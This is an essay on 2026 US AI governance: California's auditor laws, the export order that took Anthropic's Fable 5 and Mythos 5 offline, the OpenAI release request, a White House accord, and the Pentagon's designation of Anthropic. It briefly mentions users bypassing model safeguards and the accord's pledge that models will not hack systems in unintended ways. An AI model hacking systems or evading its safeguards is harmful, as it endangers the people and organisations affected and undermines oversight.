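The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the new standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so whichever side the findings favour can use them as evidence.

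The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, auditors must register before conducting or offering an audit of an AI system's compliance with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not check their own work or have a financial interest that would impair their judgement, and their reports must describe what they could not examine.

| | Ball's proposal | California's two laws |
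|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | No | No |
| What does an audited developer gain? | Protection from tort suits over misuse | Evidence it can use in court |
| What does a lax auditor risk? | Its licence and its clients' protection | Its designation or registration, and referral to the attorney general |
| Can victims of misuse still sue the developer? | Usually not | Yes |

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature, arguing that there are no objective standards yet for judging an AI auditor. According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber warned that a registry without such standards would produce inconsistent audits and create distrust. This criticism is serious because the law requires auditors to follow recognised industry standards only where they exist.

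The independence rules also weakened as the bill developed. An early draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. In the final law, the ban on seeking or accepting such a job applies only during the audit, so an auditor could join the company a week after signing a favourable report.

Staying independent is difficult even for people who try hard. METR's unpaid investigation of the July attack used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The investigators also relied on a model from the same family as the attackers. SB 813 lets auditors accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, provided the fee does not depend on the result. Free access to a model is harder to judge, because an auditor may have no other way to do the work.

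### Who can dismiss a private overseer

Private auditors reduce one kind of domination over developers. A developer that can choose among several auditors can leave a hostile one, so it doesn't have to keep the goodwill of a single agency. But the people whom the developer's models might harm cannot choose the auditor, change its standards or vote out its directors.

Voters cannot dismiss a public regulator's staff either, but they can elect a government that replaces its leadership, and people can usually challenge its decisions in court. Ball wants very few rules about how private auditors work, and he would deny the commission broad power to make rules, so that politicians cannot use it for other purposes. That restriction also means that voters who think an auditor's standards are too low would have to get the legislature to change the law.

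Credit-rating agencies are a discouraging precedent. American regulations gave their ratings legal weight, but the banks that issued securities paid for the ratings and could switch to a competitor, so the agencies had a reason to please them. The investors who relied on the ratings had no say in the choice of agency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed.

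Ball mentions a more encouraging case, although he uses it for another purpose. In 1964 the American Law Institute, a private body of legal experts, published a stricter standard of liability for defective products, and most states adopted it within a few years. The institute was unelected, but its standard was not binding until public authorities accepted it, and they could later reverse that decision.

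California's laws come closer to this second example than Ball's proposal does, because they let a judge consider an audit and still disagree with it. Under Ball's scheme, a private certificate would normally end a victim's claim before any judge considered whether the developer had been careful. This would move power from an agency that voters control indirectly to an auditor they barely control. The drawback of California's approach is that developers, especially the most careless, have less reason to volunteer for an audit.

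### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models are the hardest case for these arrangements, which depend on having a company to audit or sue. Since nobody can recall published weights, no company or government can cut users off, and a small firm or a dissident group can alter the model for its own purposes. Republicans who want people to depend less on powerful suppliers have good reason to welcome this. Montana's Act protects people who run such a model at home.

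However, the developer cannot monitor what users do with the model, and users can often remove its safeguards with very little computing power. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed their added risks, but that this could change. He also fears that any liability system would make open developers pay for every harm, however careful they had been, because a court could always find that keeping the weights private would have been safer. That seems too pessimistic, because negligence depends on whether a precaution was reasonable, and a court could decide that the public would lose too much if a useful model were closed. But a small developer might stop publishing its models long before any court had settled the question.

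Pool's rule of waiting for harm is weakest for open-weight models, because a developer cannot withdraw weights it has published. This is a strong reason to test thoroughly before release, but not necessarily to give an official the final decision. A developer could first offer the model for several months through its own servers, where it can still withdraw it, and publish the weights only if no serious danger appears.

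Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes to make dangerous technology less harmful without appointing anyone to control it. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he argues for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as air filtration against disease and software with mathematical proofs of its security. He thinks societies tend to be freer where defence is easy, because people who can protect themselves need a powerful protector less. His approach also avoids deciding in advance who can be trusted with a powerful model.

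The strongest reply is that some attacks need to succeed only once. If defences stop 99.9% of attempts and attackers make a thousand independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. A bank can survive one breach, but one release of an engineered virus could start a pandemic. Defences also take time to build. An attacker can download a new model in an afternoon, while a hospital may need months to replace old software and a city may need years to install better ventilation.

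This reply applies less strongly to software than to biology. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when both sides invest more in finding security flaws, attackers may benefit at first, but defenders eventually gain because they can find and repair most of the flaws. Human bodies are much harder to repair than code. In a sequel published in January 2025, Buterin went beyond defence and supported liability rules and, if those proved insufficient, a way to cut the world's available computing power for a year or two in an emergency.

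His programme also needs funding. Clean air in a railway station protects every passenger, so no single passenger has much reason to buy the filters. Similarly, no single user of widely used software has much reason to pay the volunteers who maintain it. A government could fund both the filters and the maintenance out of taxes without gaining any power to decide who may publish or run a model.

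## Executive control without a statute: the order against Claude Fable 5 and the White House accord

Montana's Right to Compute Act does not bind the federal government, which has imposed the most drastic American restriction on an AI model so far. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from every customer worldwide. Unlike the EU, the United States has no law that sets out when officials may take an AI model off the market.

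Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that invites developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". American oversight of frontier models is therefore officially voluntary, but how voluntary it is in practice depends on what happens to a company that declines the invitation.

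### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 came with strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that work on cyber defence. Officials then began to fear that users could bypass Fable's safeguards. The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply.

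The order required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could have access to either model. It covered everyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including some Anthropic employees. The order still allowed Americans to use both models, but according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone.

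The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka traces the complete shutdown to a decision about privacy. Anthropic does not collect its users' nationality. If it did, it could have restricted access far more narrowly. Such an order therefore rewards companies that keep files on their users, which harms liberty in a way the order's text does not show. Reddie (2026) adds in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. However, Anthropic had few alternatives because it had only ninety minutes to decide.

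Anthropic complied with the order and objected to it on the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts.

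Two weeks later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaxed the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter of 26 June, which dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations named in an annex and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

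On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. His letter lists three commitments by the company:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases;
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

The Commerce Department reserved the right to reconsider "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Anthropic went further in its own announcement, promising officials expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government evaluators, computing power for government research, and its threat reports before publication. The company no longer needed a licence but was still coordinating with officials over which other organisations could use Mythos 5. Lutnick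 posted that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to NDTV Profit (2026), even though the government's own executive order disclaims any requirement of approval.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it. These let the department send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concerned specific customers, and it was unprecedented for one to cover every foreigner.

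Bloomberg published the letter's text on 16 June, so lawyers could compare it with the law it cited. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the main regulation concerns military-intelligence use by users from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter did not explain what military-intelligence use the models made possible, and it would also have applied to a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's offices.

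The letter also cited a provision on interim controls for emerging technology. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process the statute sets out for such controls. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contains twelve questions, including what evidence he had and whether he had judged other companies' models by the same standard. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was required.

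A more basic dispute concerns the word "export". The regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, and the model's weights stay on the servers. The export bureau said in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The bureau has also traditionally classed cloud computing as a service outside these regulations.

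Commerce's best reply is that a rival can distill a model by collecting huge numbers of its answers and training its own model on them. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. If distillation lets a foreign company copy much of the model, giving that company access starts to look like a transfer. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The rule on deemed exports covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, the version a computer runs, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release of source code, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat a release of the model.

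Three days after the order, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) considered another theory in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop, say, a tool for cyberattacks. This would support a ban on such answers, but most people don't ask Fable 5 for them, so a total ban would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not separate them from other answers. He also pointed out that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters doubted whether existing law covered it.

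Rozenshtein thought the legal basis plausible before he could read the letter. After the letter was published, the Harvard essay called the legal basis novel and uncertain, and the essay's judgement seems better supported. Controlling the weights would have had a much stronger legal basis, but it would hardly have affected ordinary users.

The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. Such a case is hard to win even if the government's legal theory is weak. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a challenger has to show that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. The government also withdrew the order a week later, which let it argue that the court had nothing left to decide. American courts make an exception for disputes that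 are likely to recur but end too quickly for a ruling. If a judge declined to apply that exception here, the government could keep issuing similar short orders without any court deciding whether they are lawful.

### The request to OpenAI

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI began a preview the next day, 26 June. About 20 companies took part with government approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) used milder wording, saying that the company had "shared" their participation with the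 government. The arrangement was a form of disclosure if officials only received the list, but closer to a licence if they could remove a name from it.

OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and others who need them. It said it went along because this was the strongest path to a broad launch within weeks. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions.

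The public launch followed on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. When Solender and Curi reported that the administration had given a green light, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. In Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentions "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" and calls the government's technical abilities impressive.

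Quartz (2026) argues that the request went beyond the voluntary framework of 2 June because it produced a list of customers that the government had helped to choose. The list had some basis in the executive order, which mentions choosing "trusted partners" together with officials. But a developer can, at least on paper, decline an offer of early testing and still launch on the planned date, whereas OpenAI changed its launch because officials asked it to.

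The review also had no effect on the attack on Hugging Face, which began in the same week and in which GPT-5.6 Sol played a small part. The White House had spent two weeks discussing which customers could use GPT-5.6 safely, but the attack involved no customers, so restricting them could not have stopped it. The review may still have been useful against criminals who would have bought access.

### The accord of 29 September

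After the July attack, and similar disclosures by Anthropic and Meta, the White House turned to public promises. On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page document. It has two names, which makes the news coverage confusing. The White House calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI, but its title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, as Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* makes clear. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

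1. It monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives all the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

The accord includes a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That addresses the July attack more directly than California's SB 53 does. The accord also calls for outside audits, which SB 53 leaves out, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity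 Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories accepted that it may one day make sense to turn the measures into law.

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published on 13 October by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could still punish a company that breaks a public promise. Cato liked this arrangement because a company can choose its own auditor without waiting for the government to license one, and a court could later use the audit to tell recklessness from bad luck. But a promise of "robust" controls is vague, so an FTC lawyer would find it easier to prove that a company had hired no auditor than that its monitoring was too weak.

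Cato's complaint was about the government, whose own role the accord leaves undefined. The White House now has a Super Intelligence Task Force to deal with the companies. According to another Cato Institute commentary, the task force's vice chair, Emil Michael, has said that the government would probably reimpose export controls on a company that does not "cooperate", and that it has a wide range of other tools. The commentary adds that nobody has made clear which agency judges whether companies keep their commitments, or what counts as failing. Cooperation is not one of the four layers, so the task force could judge a company uncooperative even if it carried out all four.

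### Bantam Books, Vullo and the accord

Two Supreme Court decisions supply most of the law on jawboning. One, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), concerned a commission that Rhode Island had created to protect young people from unsuitable books. The commission could not ban books or prosecute booksellers, but it sent distributors lists of objectionable titles, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer would then visit to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the books, and four publishers sued. The Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, because people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats". It also objected that distributors got no hearing before a title was listed and no judicial review afterwards.

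*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who had run New York's Department of Financial Services, which will receive incident reports under the RAISE Act. The NRA alleged that she had offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Under the ruling, officials may criticise and persuade but may not coerce one private party into punishing or suppressing another's speech. An appeals court later ruled that Vullo was immune from paying damages, so victims of jawboning may be unable to collect damages even if they win on the principle.

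The justices drew on four considerations that lower courts use to tell persuasion from coercion. The request to OpenAI and the September accord give different answers:

| | The GPT-5.6 request | The White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | A request for a limited launch | A joint public promise |
| Officials' power over the company | Great: they had just forced a rival's models offline | Equally great |
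| Did the company perceive a threat? | Unclear: OpenAI disliked the process but expected a faster launch | Unclear: Meta's chief executive praised the accord |
| Mention of harmful consequences | None reported | None in the text, but Michael has threatened export controls |

The accord's text alone makes it a poor example of jawboning, but officials' statements make it look more like one. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward, given that the June framework was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they do not follow the framework. The Rhode Island commission's reminder about prosecution similarly attached a possible penalty to refusing something voluntary.

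It is hard to say whether such remarks coerced anyone into signing. In *Locked Down*, an essay on state control of AI, Leicht thinks developers give way partly because they fear what officials would do if they refused and partly because their own products alarm them. Shortly before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors found too dangerous. A threat adds little pressure on a company that already agrees, but it makes it impossible for outsiders to tell whether a company signed willingly or out of fear.

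The constitutional cases also protect speech, and a promise to audit a company's security doesn't suppress anyone's opinion. So the accord would probably survive a First Amendment challenge even if somebody proved that officials had pressured the signatories. Such pressure would be much more vulnerable in court if officials used it to change a model's political answers. Cato warns that a future administration could sanction a company for being "too woke" or for spreading misinformation. For now, the GPT-5.6 request is a clearer case of informal pressure than the accord, because it changed what a company did within a day.

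### Speed, secrecy and discretion

Cato's broader charge is that the executive can withdraw a model without publishing its reasons, meeting any threshold or facing an appeal. Cato is right that the government did not publish its reasons for the June order. The press published the letter, which did not explain the danger. Cato is nearly right about the threshold. The regulation requires an "unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use, but no outsider can tell how officials applied that test to Fable 5. Cato goes too far in concluding that an affected company cannot turn to the courts. Legion Legaltech sued, and a judge can ask for reasons that the public never sees, though the obstacles to winning are severe.

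The government's supporters have an answer to each part. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the case for speed persuasive: if a bypass might give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. Users lose a few days' work if the suspension is mistaken, but nobody can take back an attack tool once it is released. Secrecy can be necessary, because an official who explains how users might defeat a safeguard also tells attackers where to look. A threshold written in advance may not cover a new danger, as SB 53's definition of catastrophe probably did not cover the July attack.

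These are good reasons, but they don't justify everything the government did. The need for speed explains why officials might act before hearing the company, but not why they held no hearing afterward. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge finds good cause to extend it. The order against Anthropic needed no judge's approval and lasted 18 days.

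The argument for secrecy has a similar limit. It supports keeping technical details from the public, but not from Anthropic, which had to repair the supposed weakness and says officials at first gave it only verbal evidence. Judges can also examine secret material behind closed doors, as they do with applications for foreign-intelligence surveillance. A statute can leave officials discretion by using a broad phrase such as "serious risk", provided that somebody else can check how they interpret it.

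The order also fits the enforcement argument badly, because nationality is a poor guide to who attacks whom. As written, it would have left an American criminal free to use Fable 5 while barring a French hospital's security team. States distinguish citizens from foreigners for many national security reasons, some of them sound, but not usually to protect one person's freedom from another's interference. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers protested that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work.

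Rozenshtein noted that the ban on foreign employees might also shut out some of the researchers who could fix the fault. Lutnick restored their access to Mythos 5 two weeks later. The agency might have avoided this mistake by spending perhaps an afternoon consulting a few engineers before sending the letter.

Critics of the shutdown also argued that it gave Chinese developers of open models time to catch up. The free-market R Street Institute doubts that export controls can work at all without a physical chokepoint, such as a crate of chips with serial numbers. That doubt is fair for a model that people have already downloaded, but it seems too strong for one on its developer's own servers, which the developer can switch off, as Anthropic did. Executive orders of this kind therefore restrain American companies that keep control of their models much more effectively than foreign companies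 that release theirs for download.

### Power that remains after 18 days

On Berlin's definition, the restriction on Fable 5 ended when Anthropic could offer the model to everyone again. By then, customers had suffered 18 days of obstruction, some of it expensive. Freedom as non-domination depends on the power the government holds, so what Commerce could still do on 1 July matters.

Pettit's test is whether Commerce can interfere at will and with impunity. It can still interfere, because Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change". It can do so more or less at will, since circumstances in the AI industry change almost daily. Spencer Fane's lawyers note that the letter contains no criteria for bringing the requirement back and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal. They add that customers whose businesses the order disrupted had no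 say when it began or ended. Impunity is harder to judge. Officials had to answer questions from the press and a House committee, but they have not yet lost any power as a result.

So the power still dominates, and the June order probably made it stronger. Developers who might have doubted before 12 June that a private letter could close a commercial model now know that it can.

Someone who agrees with Paley would object that this only means Commerce might interfere again, and that a careful developer loses very little if officials use the power only in real emergencies. A republican would answer that the developer must still keep officials convinced that it is careful, by standards that only the officials know. There is some sign of this: OpenAI accepted a process it disliked while its rival's models were offline, and Anthropic kept consulting officials about Mythos 5 after it was no longer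 legally required to. But either company might have done the same out of simple prudence about a dangerous product. To find out which motive mattered, a developer would have to refuse a request openly, and Leicht observes that developers "never call the bluff".

Unlike Pettit's slave, though, Anthropic can bargain. Leicht describes the government and the laboratories as dependent on each other, because Washington needs the laboratories for its strategic lead and for the stock market. Anthropic got its models back in less than three weeks. It was also in a separate dispute with the Pentagon at the time, which led some observers to suspect that officials had singled it out. If they were right, the company's economic importance did not prevent the order, although it may have made the order shorter.

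Published rules would reduce this domination without taking away the power to act in an emergency. Anthropic has asked for such rules, Cato wants limits on the government to match those on industry, and members of both parties criticised Commerce's approach at the July hearing. Kessler told them he expected more rules on model releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

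The existing rules are partly secret. The June executive order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", and Leicht reports that the administration then refused to publish its framework. A secret test would fail Locke's standard even if officials applied it fairly, because the company taking it could not prepare and nobody else could tell whether they had.

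Government by private negotiation also affects pluralism. In June officials helped decide which organisations could use the strongest American models, first through the annex to Lutnick's letter and then through OpenAI's list of about 20 companies. There was no published procedure for a small security firm or a university to get onto either list. OpenAI could spare technical experts to stay in Washington, and Anthropic could promise whole teams and a share of its computing power. A start-up with twenty engineers could do neither, and might find a strict published rule much easier to live with than a friendly relationship with officials that it lacks the resources to maintain.

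## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon over its exclusion from public contracts when the Commerce Department's export order took the company's newest models offline in June 2026. A government may choose its suppliers, like any customer, but the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, did more than cancel a purchase. Two federal courts have ruled on whether it was allowed to, and they reached opposite results on largely the same facts. The rulings are unusually direct evidence on the enforcement argument's fourth premise, that the law also binds the public authority.

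### From a contract to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin recounts the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its policy for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon finds and kills people without human involvement. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

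In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

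On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger and the second as indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

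The next afternoon President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer with military contracts from using Claude even for payroll.

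Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. It rested on a four-page risk memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei and later became vice chair of the White House task force on AI. On the morning of 4 March, two days after writing the memo, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Anthropic received notice of the designation the same day and sued in two courts on 9 March.

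### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

Hegseth had used two statutes that each let him keep a risky supplier out of sensitive government technology. Anthropic could challenge his use of the first in a federal trial court, but challenges to the use of the second go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Congress wrote it in | 2010 | 2018 |
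| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does it require bad intent? | Yes, according to Lin | No, by two votes to one |
| Result | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September |

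Michael had argued that Anthropic's terms would give it a veto over military operations and that this met the definition in § 3252. Lin disagreed because she read the statute as a defence against covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a component, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. In her view, asking awkward questions or bargaining stubbornly does not make a supplier an adversary of the United States.

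She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedures. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic. The statute requires the Secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. In his letters to the committees, Hegseth said only that none were available.

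The memo was also wrong on a technical point. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and each replacement must first pass the Pentagon's tests. The government dropped this claim during the case and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin replied that any maker of opaque AI models could do that.

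The D.C. Circuit read the newer statute, § 4713, more broadly. According to the National Law Review, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. On this reading, the statute covers what a supplier does to a product's function, regardless of its reasons. Katsas accepted that Lin could reasonably find no bad motive, because § 4713, unlike § 3252, does not require one.

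The wording explains only part of the difference. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the court relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to supply updates and on tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had later fixed those problems. Katsas was also more willing than Lin to trust the Pentagon's judgement. According to the Associated Press (2026), he wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" manipulation. Lin looked for a concrete reason to suspect manipulation and found none.

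Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. Courts often assume that a general phrase at the end of a list shares the character of the specific terms before it, and two of the earlier terms, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", describe hostile acts. If the phrase covered every deliberate change to a product, Congress would hardly have needed to mention sabotage. In the majority's favour, Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in 2010. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, answers that Congress's own description of the threats it had in mind conflicts with the dictionary definition the court relied on.

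The majority's reading would cover nearly every supplier of modern software. A company might qualify because it can send out updates or cut off a customer for not paying. Every frontier developer might also qualify, because they all train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions for making nerve gas. The Secretary's power would then depend on his finding that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The court let him satisfy the second requirement by preferring a "clean break" to the cost and delay of reviewing Claude's uses one by one. The breadth of the majority's definition is a good reason to prefer Henderson's reading, because legislators who set conditions on a power presumably want them to limit it.

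### Punishment for refusing or for criticising

Anthropic also claimed that officials had punished it for its opinions. To win this claim, it had to show that its speech was protected, that officials had taken harmful action against it, and that the speech was the cause. Both courts accepted the first two points but disagreed about whether the speech was the cause.

Lin relied heavily on what officials had written. Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in a post, and Michael listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in a memo among the reasons the risk had grown. Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain concern about Anthropic before the argument became public. The government also told her that it feared secret tampering whatever contract the company signed. She reasoned that, if so, the refusal to sign could not by itself explain the designation.

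Katsas relied on the order of events, in a passage that Reason reproduces. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a contract. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the negotiations continued. The Pentagon acted only after he finally refused the clause. Katsas concluded that the dispute was about a contract, and he gave little weight to the insults in Hegseth's post.

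His account explains well why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude. It does not explain why Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, since an aircraft maker's use of Claude for payroll would not affect how the armed forces use AI. Government lawyers conceded to Lin that no statute authorised this boycott. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion under § 4713, while Lin also had to consider the President's order and the boycott. Each court may therefore be right about the measures it examined.

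The courts also disagreed about whether the Pentagon had to hear from Anthropic before excluding it. The Fifth Amendment normally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government labels it a danger and bars it from work it could otherwise compete for. Lin found no emergency that could justify skipping this step, and she thought Anthropic could easily have used a hearing to correct Michael's mistake about the company's access to Claude. The D.C. Circuit held that a chance to object afterwards was enough because the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly.

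The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove the software, which weakens the argument that it had to act urgently. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the military also used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed. An army needs time to replace working software, and it may reasonably want to stop new systems from depending on a supplier it distrusts. But the Pentagon could have sent Anthropic the memo and waited two weeks for a reply without prolonging the 180 days.

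### Who decides on lawful military uses

The government's best argument is that in a democracy, officials whom voters can remove should decide which lawful uses of a military tool are acceptable, and voters cannot remove Amodei. This argument does not depend on Anthropic being an enemy. On the democratic account of non-domination, a company that could forbid a lawful operation would hold the kind of uncontrolled power that republican theorists fear. Amodei accepted part of this argument in February, when he said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

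Anthropic's limits also raise a practical worry about delays in combat. Michael stated in court papers that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond one of them. An officer under attack from a swarm of drones can't wait for that permission. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operations beyond its written policy, and she treated the phone call as an offer to make exceptions. But a commander could still reasonably dislike having to call for an exception.

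Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, filed a brief for the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over the lawful uses of a critical system. He agrees with her that officials cannot end a court's review just by invoking national security.

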